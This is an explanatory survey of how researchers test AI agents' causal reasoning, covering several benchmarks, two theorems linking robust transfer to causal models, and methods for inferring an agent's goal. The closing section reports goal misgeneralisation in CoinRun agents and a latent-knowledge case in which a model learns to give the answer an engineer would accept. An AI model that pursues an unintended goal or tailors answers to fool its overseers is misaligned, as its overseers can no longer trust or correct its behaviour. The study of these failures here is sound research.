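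The other 204 adults helped to show whether it matters who chooses the tests. Half, the passive observers, watched an active player's tests and their results. The rest proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the "all of" rule, 69% of active players identified exactly the right objects, against 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. Observers had the same evidence as active players, so people apparently learn more from tests that answer a question they already have in mind. The proposers' result is harder to interpret, because thinking up one test and then seeing the result of another is confusing, and that alone could explain their poor score.

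Models also have trouble both choosing tests and interpreting the results. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the ideal program's test results for an eight-object "all of" machine, every model improved, but all except one still fell short of near-perfect accuracy. The basic puzzle is no longer difficult for newer models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the company Amigo AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it every time under both rules.

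### Good predictions from a bad graph

In *CausaLab* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues use a simulated laboratory with a new structural causal model in each episode. The model has three to seven variables, such as a crystal's temperature, radiation and resonance frequency. The agent reads some earlier measurements, experiments by changing properties of one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations. At each step it also writes down its current hypothesis for the causal graph and the frequency equation, so the researchers can compare both with the true model.

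They score the graph with *F1*, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the agent's arrows that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true arrows that the agent found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The chocolate graph has three arrows. Suppose an agent submits four: two correct ones, one that points the wrong way (research spending → wealth) and one that doesn't exist (chocolate → laureates). Its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.57, where a perfect graph would score 1.

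With six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly from observation alone, but its graphs had an F1 of 0.47. With a mixture of observations and experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, while the F1 of its graphs rose to 0.80. A tester who looked only at predictions would have concluded that experiments made the agent worse.

The two scores can differ so much because predicting the second crystal's frequency takes less knowledge than getting all the arrows right. The agent sees every other property of that crystal, so it needs only the equation for frequency and can predict correctly even if it has the arrows among the other five variables wrong. Accurate predictions alongside a low F1 therefore needn't be luck, but the low F1 does suggest that the agent would often be wrong about how changing the temperature affects the rest of the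 crystal.

Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a ready-made series of good experiments. In four-variable systems, the share of its predictions that were correct rose from 48% to 90%, but its F1 fell. Like the adults who watched somebody else's tests, it recovered the structure less well when it hadn't chosen the experiments.

An F1 score also needs to be compared with the score from guessing. Deb and colleagues found that random graphs scored 23.6% on their benchmark, while GPT-5.4, which could run experiments, scored 22.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%. Guessing did so well because the graphs were dense, with arrows between most pairs of variables in the five-variable graphs. On sparser graphs, the random score fell to 16.9%. PC, an established statistical method, scored 42.7% when combined with a simple rule for choosing experiments. It submitted few arrows,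 but 67% of them were correct, compared with about 35% of the models' arrows.

### Making the agent pay for evidence

Liu, Peng and colleagues released *Causal Discovery Bench* in November 2026. An agent has to name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate the strength of each. The variables have random strings for names. To reflect the cost of experiments in science, the benchmark gives the agent a fixed budget to spend on observations or more expensive experiments, which set chosen variables to one value in half the sample and another value in the other half. *Exact recovery* means naming every direct cause and nothing else.

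Thirteen models completed 3,802 episodes. Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer about a variable to the earliest step that failed: designing an experiment that isolates the direct effect, testing every candidate, taking a large enough sample, or interpreting the evidence. They attributed 94.5% of these errors to the steps before interpretation.

That figure probably overstates how well the models interpret evidence. An agent that never tests a variable can't misread the results, so failures at earlier steps may hide mistakes it would have made in interpretation. The method also counts a variable as untested if the agent judged it from observations alone, so it records a misreading of observational data as a missing experiment. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers gave it controlled experiments, but in only 9 of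 15 when the experiments were uncontrolled. It could have obtained better evidence in both conditions, and failing to notice that the evidence is inadequate is arguably a mistake of interpretation too.

The researchers then tried several ways to help.

| Change | Exact recovery | Controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A budget 125 times larger | From 17% to 78% | From none to 15% of episodes |
| A cap on the size of each purchase | From 21% to 64% | From 22% to 73% of episodes |
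| A written five-step procedure, for three models | 87%, 73% and 40% afterwards | From none to between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode |

With the larger budget, the agent tested every variable but usually still didn't hold the others fixed. That gives the right answer when every cause acts directly, rather than through an intermediate variable as wealth does through research spending. Uncontrolled experiments caused 1% of the errors in graphs without intermediate variables and 44% in graphs with them. A test without intermediate variables therefore can't show whether an agent knows how to control an experiment.

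The cap helped because it effectively set the sample size. A reliable experiment needed about 6.6 cases, and exact recovery was highest when the cap was 7. The written procedure specified which comparison to make. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can give models the behaviour but not the capability. This seems too strong, because three models ran controlled experiments without prompting, and two of them reached only 60% and 53%, less than two of the three models that had the procedure.

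The remaining one was GPT-6 Astra, which achieved exact recovery in all 15 of its instances. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the instances are independent, it gets all 15 right with probability $p^{15}$. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the rate at which a perfect record would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$p^{15} = 0.025 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 0.025^{1/15} \approx 0.78$$

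A model that fails in more than a fifth of cases could therefore still produce this result with some luck. Raising the lower limit to 95% would require 72 successes in a row. Fifteen instances are enough to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a model that gets six right, but not from one that gets 14.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence of causal reasoning if a simple method can get it. Liu and colleagues wrote a script that screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment on each and applies a standard significance test. With the default budget, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that it can use a textbook procedure without a reminder, which most of the other models did not do. It is little evidence of how the model would do on problems that have no textbook procedure.

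### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

Another study from the same month attributes more of the failure to interpretation. For *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), Gogleva, Charman and colleagues simulated organisms with 20 genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Seven models ran experiments, named the fault and then proposed a treatment. At medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms to health, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for the fault.

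The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would have distinguished the real fault from the others. In 91% of sessions where such experiments existed, the agent ran at least one before giving its diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. Running more experiments didn't help. Sessions with more experiments than usual for the model ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer.

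To find the weak step, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models a full record of somebody else's experiments and two possible faults. When the record also included the result each fault would produce in every experiment, the models chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to predict these results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. So they could spot and understand the decisive result, but often couldn't work out what each fault implied.

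This may reconcile the study with the 94.5% figure. An agent that can't derive what rival explanations predict will struggle to choose an experiment that separates them, or to interpret the result if it runs one by chance. The two groups also set different standards of evidence. Gogleva and colleagues required one experiment that told two faults apart, while Liu and colleagues required a controlled comparison with a large enough sample. The weakness probably also varies by model. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) assigns a main cause to each of 50 failed attempts to discover the laws of invented physical worlds. Eight of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from experiments that tested only what its preferred hypothesis predicted, compared with one of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often failed because it never considered the right kind of law.

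Testing only a favourite hypothesis is a form of *confirmation bias*. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, but the real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 7 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the suspected one.

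*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) repeated this experiment with eleven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, proposed about two triples that contradicted its current guess for every three that agreed with it. Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, proposed one for every seven. Models that proposed a higher proportion of contradicting triples found more of the rules. Prompts to think in opposites or to track two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reason at length before answering, but had mixed results among the other five.

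A low share of contradictory tests isn't always a fault, though. If the real rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can still fail and refute it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and used mostly broad rules, which favour contradictory tests. The share also misses part of the skill. In their data, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41%, although its share of contradictory tests fell.

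Agents also tend to stop before they have checked their answer. In the four- and five-variable versions of CausaLab, they left about half of their experiments unused whether they succeeded or not. The failed runs typically ended with an equation that contradicted data the agent already had. When Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent compared its hypothesis with all its data, GPT-5-mini's correct predictions rose from 48% to 60%. That is only six more successes on 50 graphs, so some of the gain may be luck. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found the same tendency in an audit of more than 25,000 runs of research agents. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

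### Choosing what to score, hide and charge for

These experiments leave a designer with three things to score, and an agent can do well on each for the wrong reasons.

| Score | Suitable for a claim that the agent can... | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, such as a prediction or a cure | get useful results | The agent may fit one equation, or treat a symptom |
| The recovered mechanism, such as the graph | explain the system | Guesses score well on dense graphs, and a small graph may come out right by luck |
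| The experiments | investigate something new | An agent may run good experiments and misread them, or reach a sound answer by another method |

Correct answers can also be evidence that the agent has learned the mechanism if it gives them under enough different conditions, and some theorems make this precise. If a test asks for only one prediction per system, a designer who wants to claim that the agent understands causes should score its account of the mechanism. The experiments then help to explain the score. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of the relationships they had to judge but still named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of cases. Only the record of experiments distinguishes those successes from others.

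Hiding meaningful names is the usual defence against causal parrots. Liu and colleagues used random strings, and Gogleva and colleagues invented their gene names. In CausaLab, the properties have familiar names but the connections are drawn at random, so what a model remembers about a property such as temperature is as likely to mislead as to help. A designer can use both methods on the same graph. A model that does well with random strings but badly with familiar names is letting memory override the evidence. However, hiding names also prevents a model from using background knowledge, which good scientists rely on to decide which experiments are worth running. A model's score with hidden names may therefore underestimate how useful it would be in a real laboratory.

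The budget should be large enough for a competent method and too small for brute force. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost of a sensible strategy and gave agents five times that amount. Their script succeeded almost always with this budget, but in only 60 of 300 trials with a fifth of it. The main cost is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ when the outcome has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each of the two groups needs about

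$$n = \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

cases. With a variance of 0.1 and an effect of 0.5, that is 6.4, so 7 cases per group. An effect half as large needs four times as many. Without this calculation, a designer could easily set a budget that no agent could succeed with, and would then mistake a shortage of data for poor reasoning.

### What small worlds leave out

All of these worlds come with a list of variables, but a doctor or an engineer often has to decide what to measure, and may not have considered the real cause. Deb and colleagues and Liu and colleagues exclude hidden causes by design. Yang and colleagues include them in some episodes, and GPT-5-mini's correct predictions fell from 48% to between 26% and 40% when an invisible disturbance could affect the frequency. They also tell the agent what type of equation to expect. Replacing linear equations with quadratic ones halved the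 same model's success rate to 24%, although it still found plausible causes.

The rules also usually stay fixed. Alderete and colleagues built a blicket detector that silently switches to a different rule after the agent has made it light a few times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 87% of these puzzles without special help. Of its 14 failures in 110 attempts, 12 happened because it answered just after the switch, before any test could reveal the change. When it saw evidence of a new rule, it almost always worked out what the rule was. In another version, the detector lit only 70% of the time when the right objects were on it, and accuracy was between 73% and 77%, even with extra software to guide the model.

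Simulated experiments are also safe, instant and easy to repeat. An agent can switch off a gene in an invented organism and restore it a moment later. Real experiments can destroy the sample or harm a patient, so a good investigator sometimes has to settle for observation. Simulated interventions don't always fix a variable's value, as $do(C=6)$ does. In CausaLab, setting a property changes only its baseline, and its usual causes still act on it. This is like giving everyone chocolate on top of what they already buy, and is probably closer to most real experiments than fixing everybody's diet.

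Almost none of these tests cover counterfactuals. The blicket detector, CausaLab and Causal Discovery Bench test whether an agent can find a mechanism or predict a result, but not whether it can say what would have happened to a particular case if something had been different. Counterfactual questions would be easy to add to Liu and colleagues' simulation, because every simulated individual keeps the same noise terms throughout. The tester could show the agent one individual's data, ask what the outcome would have been with one variable changed, and rerun the simulation with that change to check the answer.

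## Whether success at transfer proves that an agent has a causal model

If an agent could transfer well only by knowing what causes what, an evaluator could test transfer and infer causal knowledge from the result, instead of using a separate set of tasks for each. Two theorems from Google DeepMind support a version of this idea, but they require much broader success than transfer benchmarks measure.

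### Coping with every change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that makes nearly the best decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment. To decide well there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

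A *distribution shift* is a change in how likely the various states of the environment are, compared with training. Richens and Everitt consider shifts that result from interventions. A *local* intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting it to a fixed value or swapping yes and no. A *mixture* picks one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities. *Regret* is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible decision-maker:

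$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the payoff, $\pi$ is the agent's rule for making decisions, $\pi^*$ is the best possible rule and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average under that rule. Suppose the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every mixture of local interventions. Its decisions then determine a causal graph and a set of probabilities $P'$ that satisfy

$$\left|P'(v \mid pa) - P(v \mid pa)\right| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

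for every variable that influences the payoff. $P(v \mid pa)$ is the true probability that the variable has the value $v$ when its direct causes have the values $pa$. The permitted error $\gamma$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. If the agent has some regret, the recovered graph may lack weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. The converse also holds, since an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under all these shifts.

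### How decisions reveal causes

The proof is a procedure for reconstructing the causal model from the agent's decisions. An invented example shows the main step. Half the patients on a ward have an infection. Painful inflammation affects 80% of the infected patients and 20% of the others. An agent decides whether to give everyone a painkiller, which changes neither condition. If it gives the drug, it scores 3 for each patient with inflammation and −2 for each patient without it, because of side effects. If it withholds the drug, it scores 0. The agent can't see who has which condition, so it should give the painkiller whenever the chance of inflammation is above 40%.

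A tester wants to use the agent's decisions to work out $p$, the proportion of people who would have inflammation if everybody were infected. The agent would give the painkiller in that case, but this shows only that $p$ is above 0.4. The tester therefore uses a mixture in which everybody is infected with probability $q$, and otherwise nobody has inflammation. The overall chance of inflammation is then $qp$, and a perfect agent switches from withholding the painkiller to giving it when $qp$ reaches 0.4. The agent switches at $q = 0.5$, so $p = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

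A similar mixture gives 20% for a ward without infections. Inflammation therefore responds to infection, and the arrow can't also point from inflammation to infection because these graphs contain no loops.

An agent with some regret may switch slightly early or late. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the switch can come anywhere between $q = 0.475$ and $q = 0.525$, which puts the estimate of $p$ between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling $\delta$ roughly doubles that range. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. When they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in payoff between the two decisions, it still found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

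### Passing with the arrow backwards

Suppose the agent has the causal arrow backwards and believes that inflammation makes people prone to infection. Its figures for the ordinary ward are right (50% of patients have each condition and 40% have both), so further observation of that ward would never correct the mistake. In the agent's model, changing the infection rate does not affect inflammation.

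| Shift | True chance of inflammation | Agent's estimate | Best decision | Agent's decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Give | Give | 0 |
| Everybody infected | 80% | 50% | Give | Give | 0 |
| Everybody inflamed | 100% | 100% | Give | Give | 0 |
| Nobody inflamed | 0% | 0% | Withhold | Withhold | 0 |
| Nobody infected | 20% | 50% | Withhold | Give | 1 |

A test with only the first four conditions would give this agent a perfect score. Its estimate in the second condition is wrong by 30 percentage points, but the error doesn't change its decision. Curing all the infections reveals that the agent's graph is wrong, because the agent then gives a painkiller that does more harm than good. The mixture in the proof would reveal this too, because the agent doesn't switch until $q$ reaches 0.8.

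### What the theorem assumes

- The agent copes with every mixture of local interventions on the relevant variables, including variables that it can't observe.
- It knows which shift has happened. This makes the task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced shifts also needs a causal model.
- Its decision affects the payoff but not the environment, as in diagnosis or classification. This excludes most games and robot tasks, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
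- The best decision depends on the environment. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing.
- The tester knows the payoffs and the full list of variables, including any common causes.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

The first assumption is the hardest to check. Measures of transfer such as initial advantage or time saved don't establish it, because they compare the agent with an untrained one. An agent can do much better than an untrained agent and still have high regret.

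Richens and Everitt's proof applies to any agent, however it reaches its decisions, so it addresses the objection that an agent might manage with useful habits and no causal knowledge. Earlier work on *transportability theory* had established what causal knowledge is needed for transfer, but only for learners whose assumptions are all causal. Richens and Everitt point out that using that theory to show that agents need causal knowledge would assume the conclusion.

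The theorem is so general that even a giant lookup table with the best decision for every shift would satisfy it. The table would "contain" a causal model only in the sense that a tester could reconstruct one from it. Satisfying the theorem is therefore enough to support a claim about what a system can do, but a claim that the system reasons about causes needs other evidence.

### Extracting predictions from goals

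The second theorem covers agents whose actions do change the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can reach many multi-step goals must have learned to predict what its actions do. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

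The *depth* of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals that the agent must complete in order. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ achieves every goal up to that depth at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $t$ is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, a tester can extract an estimate of $t$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

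$$\sqrt{\frac{2t(1-t)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The extraction works by offering the agent two incompatible ways to succeed. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time, and the tester wants to recover this figure. The robot can press a red button and then open the door at most $k$ times in ten tries, or press a blue button and then open it more than $k$ times. Its first press shows which it expects to be easier. A perfect agent presses blue when $k$ is 2, because three or more successes have a probability of 62%, and switches to red when $k$ is 3, because three or fewer have a probability of 65%. The tester subtracts a half from this switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 tries, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate improves to 0.295.

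Each try adds two sub-goals, reaching the door and getting the required result, and the button adds one to the total. A goal with ten tries therefore has depth 21, and one with 100 tries has depth 201.

| Agent | Goal depth | Largest possible error for the door |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 21 | 0.14 |
| Perfect | 201 | 0.05 |
| Succeeds half as often as the best agent | 201 | 0.06 |
| Succeeds a tenth as often as the best agent | 201 | 0.14 |

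Even a fairly incompetent agent therefore needs an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, the guarantee allows an error of about one percentage point at depth 201, even for a perfect agent, so the agent might treat the accident as impossible. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters has to test directly how the agent handles them.

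The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely. If pushing and pulling open a door equally often, either choice is optimal whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so the choice reveals nothing about the probability. The longer goals reveal it because they make the agent compare the probability with a number that the tester controls.

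Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For goals up to depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment does not show that an agent built without this ability would acquire a model.

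The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because an agent can keep consulting the world. Richens and colleagues reply that an agent must learn a model to reach long-term goals reliably, whatever the training method. They concede that the model may be only implicit in the agent's choices, and that their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan. So Brooks could still be right that a capable agent doesn't need an *explicit* model.

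The extracted model is also less than a full causal model, because it covers what actions do but not necessarily how two variables that change at the same moment affect each other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in an unchanged one. The 2024 theorem therefore doesn't apply to an evaluation that tests only new goals, however well the agent does.

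### Planetary orbits without gravity

An agent can predict well even if it has the wrong mechanism. In CausaLab, accurate forecasts came with poor causal graphs. Similarly, Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses predicts where a planet will be, but it was Isaac Newton who explained the orbits, by a force that also governs other motions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in unseen solar systems. To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers developed an *inductive-bias probe*, which examines how a model generalises from a small amount of new data.

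The board game Othello gives a simpler illustration of the probe. The tester randomly labels every possible board 0 or 1, briefly trains a copy of the model on a few labelled games, and asks for the labels of other games. Repeating this with many random labellings gives two measures:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same board})$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different boards})$$

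A model that relies on the board position should treat two sequences of Othello moves alike if they lead to the same position, and should often treat them differently if they don't. R-IB measures the first and D-IB the second, and a perfect score on each is 1. Both are necessary, because a model that gives the answer 1 for every sequence has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. One without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

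The trained Othello models had apparently learned less than the full board position. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct positions, the models often misplaced pieces but still got the legal next moves right. Predicting the next move had never required them to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. Across the networks tested, those with better probe scores also transferred better to new questions about the board, such as who had more pieces.

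For the orbits, the researchers trained the model further to predict gravitational force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a light planet's mass barely affects its path, so it is hard to infer from positions. This may explain some of the bad force predictions, but the model also did poorly on the broader probe.

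Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that much of the failure came from the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

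When the network was given 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while the reverse was true with two positions. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because together they give the planet's location and velocity. The network given 100 positions predicted long stretches of orbit better, since fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A tester who chose the better predictor would therefore have chosen the network that better encoded Kepler's ellipse over the one that better encoded Newton's force.

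This reply shows that the type of mechanism a network learns depends on its design, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues measured how easily they could read the force out of the network's activity, but Vafa and colleagues had already objected that this doesn't show which information a model relies on when it learns something new. The reply also uses a simpler problem in which every sun pulls equally strongly, so force per unit of mass depends only on position.

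### How many shifts a test needs

None of this contradicts the theorems, because the 2024 theorem applies only to success after interventions and the 2025 theorem only to agents that choose actions in pursuit of goals. The orbit model had to predict the motion of undisturbed planets in solar systems generated in the same way as its training data. Kepler's and Newton's methods give the same predictions in those conditions, so the test could not distinguish between them.

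Giving a planet a sudden push would show which of the two methods a network uses. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while one that computes the force would need only two positions after the push. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will generalise better to unfamiliar situations, and the push would test this directly. Doubling the sun's mass would be less suitable unless the network could detect the change, because even a Newtonian model would otherwise use the wrong mass.

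Testing every shift is impractical. The proof of the 2024 theorem recovers the probabilities of each variable under every setting of the others. With ten yes-or-no variables, that is 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 probabilities. Finding each switching point to within one percentage point takes about seven decisions, so the full test takes about 36,000. A designer who knows that each variable has only a few direct causes needs far fewer decisions.

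Random sampling requires less testing but proves less. If a wrong model leads to bad decisions in 5% of shifts, ten random shifts will miss the problem 60% of the time, and it takes 59 for a 95% chance of catching it. Passing all 59 would be good evidence that the agent rarely fails under shifts of that kind, but it would not establish that the agent's causal graph is right, because an error in the graph might matter only in rare cases.

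A designer with a limited budget does better to list the wrong models an agent could plausibly have learned and, for each one, include a shift under which it leads to a clearly worse decision than the true model. On the ward, "nobody infected" is such a shift for the model with the causal arrow reversed, and three extra shifts that leave the decision unchanged add nothing. The designer should keep the chosen shifts out of training, as with any other test tasks.

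Failure at transfer is weaker evidence about whether an agent has a causal model than success is. An agent may have an accurate model and still plan badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, or it may not have understood which shift took place. To conclude that an agent lacks a causal model, an evaluator has to test its causal knowledge separately, for example by asking it to predict the result of an intervention before it acts.

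## Finding out what goal an agent has

A tester can't tell whether an agent has kept its goal without knowing what that goal was. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut the company's energy bill, and in the third week the agent starts cancelling deliveries. The agent's goal may have changed, or it may have been trying to cut all spending from the start. Its behaviour in the first two weeks could be the same in both cases.

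### Where goals come from, and what "autonomous" covers

An *assigned goal* is one that somebody gives the agent at the start, usually in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it begins work. An *inferred goal* is one that the agent works out from its surroundings, as when a player discovers that a game level ends once a certain shape reaches a certain square. A *self-formed goal* is one that the agent adopts although nobody asked for it, such as a household robot's goal of sorting the bookshelves by colour when nobody has told it to.

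Authors who call general intelligence "autonomous" don't always mean that it forms its own goals. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and treat forming and achieving objectives as a separate dimension. So an agent could be highly autonomous while spending a year on a goal that somebody else chose. Voss (2002), in a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, applies the word to learning. A general intelligence has to gather knowledge by itself, through observation and experiment, but its goals may be built in, come from outside or be its own. Goertzel and Pennachin's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, includes "autonomous self-control" but doesn't specify where the goals come from either. The technical report on *ARC-AGI-3* links autonomy to goal-setting most closely. It calls goal-setting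 a "cornerstone of autonomy" and expects the agent to pick its targets partly from its "own intrinsic drive".

### The agent that ran past the coin

Training can also leave an agent with a goal that nobody specified. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

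This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent's abilities carry over to new conditions but it pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from *goal misspecification*, where developers reward the wrong thing. In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal.

The training levels couldn't have revealed the problem, because several goals produce the same run in them.

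| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is to move right | If the goal is the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end (training) | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Runs through the wall | Stays at the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" fits best of the three goals. "Move away from the starting point" fits just as well, and telling the two apart would require another test, such as starting the agent in the middle of the level.

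Another part of the same system pointed to a different goal. The algorithm trains an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. A tester who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

Counting coins would also have been a poor test of the agent's goal. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin often lies in the way. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

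More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But the designers have to know which features to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

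Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on one object and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes with every possible pair from 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. When each object was given a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on a second object still valued features of the first, even features that the second one lacked. The most recent training objective therefore doesn't reliably indicate an agent's goal, which matters for language models because developers train them in several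 stages.

The same ambiguity arises with language models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained on labels that are always correct. The model may learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies give the correct label throughout training and differ only on cases that would fool the engineer.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

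If several goals fit, a tester can at least measure how well each one fits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) compares two predictions of an agent's choices. One assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of skill, and the other that it chooses at random:

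$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $U$ is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to the supposed goal.
- $D$ is one decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the agent can observe when making it, and $|D|$ is the number of options.
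- $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies. For every possible level of success at $U$, it contains the most random policy that achieves that level. This avoids assuming that only a perfect agent has a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model policy also does so 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the average log-probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A policy that guesses at random gives them ln 0.5 = −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

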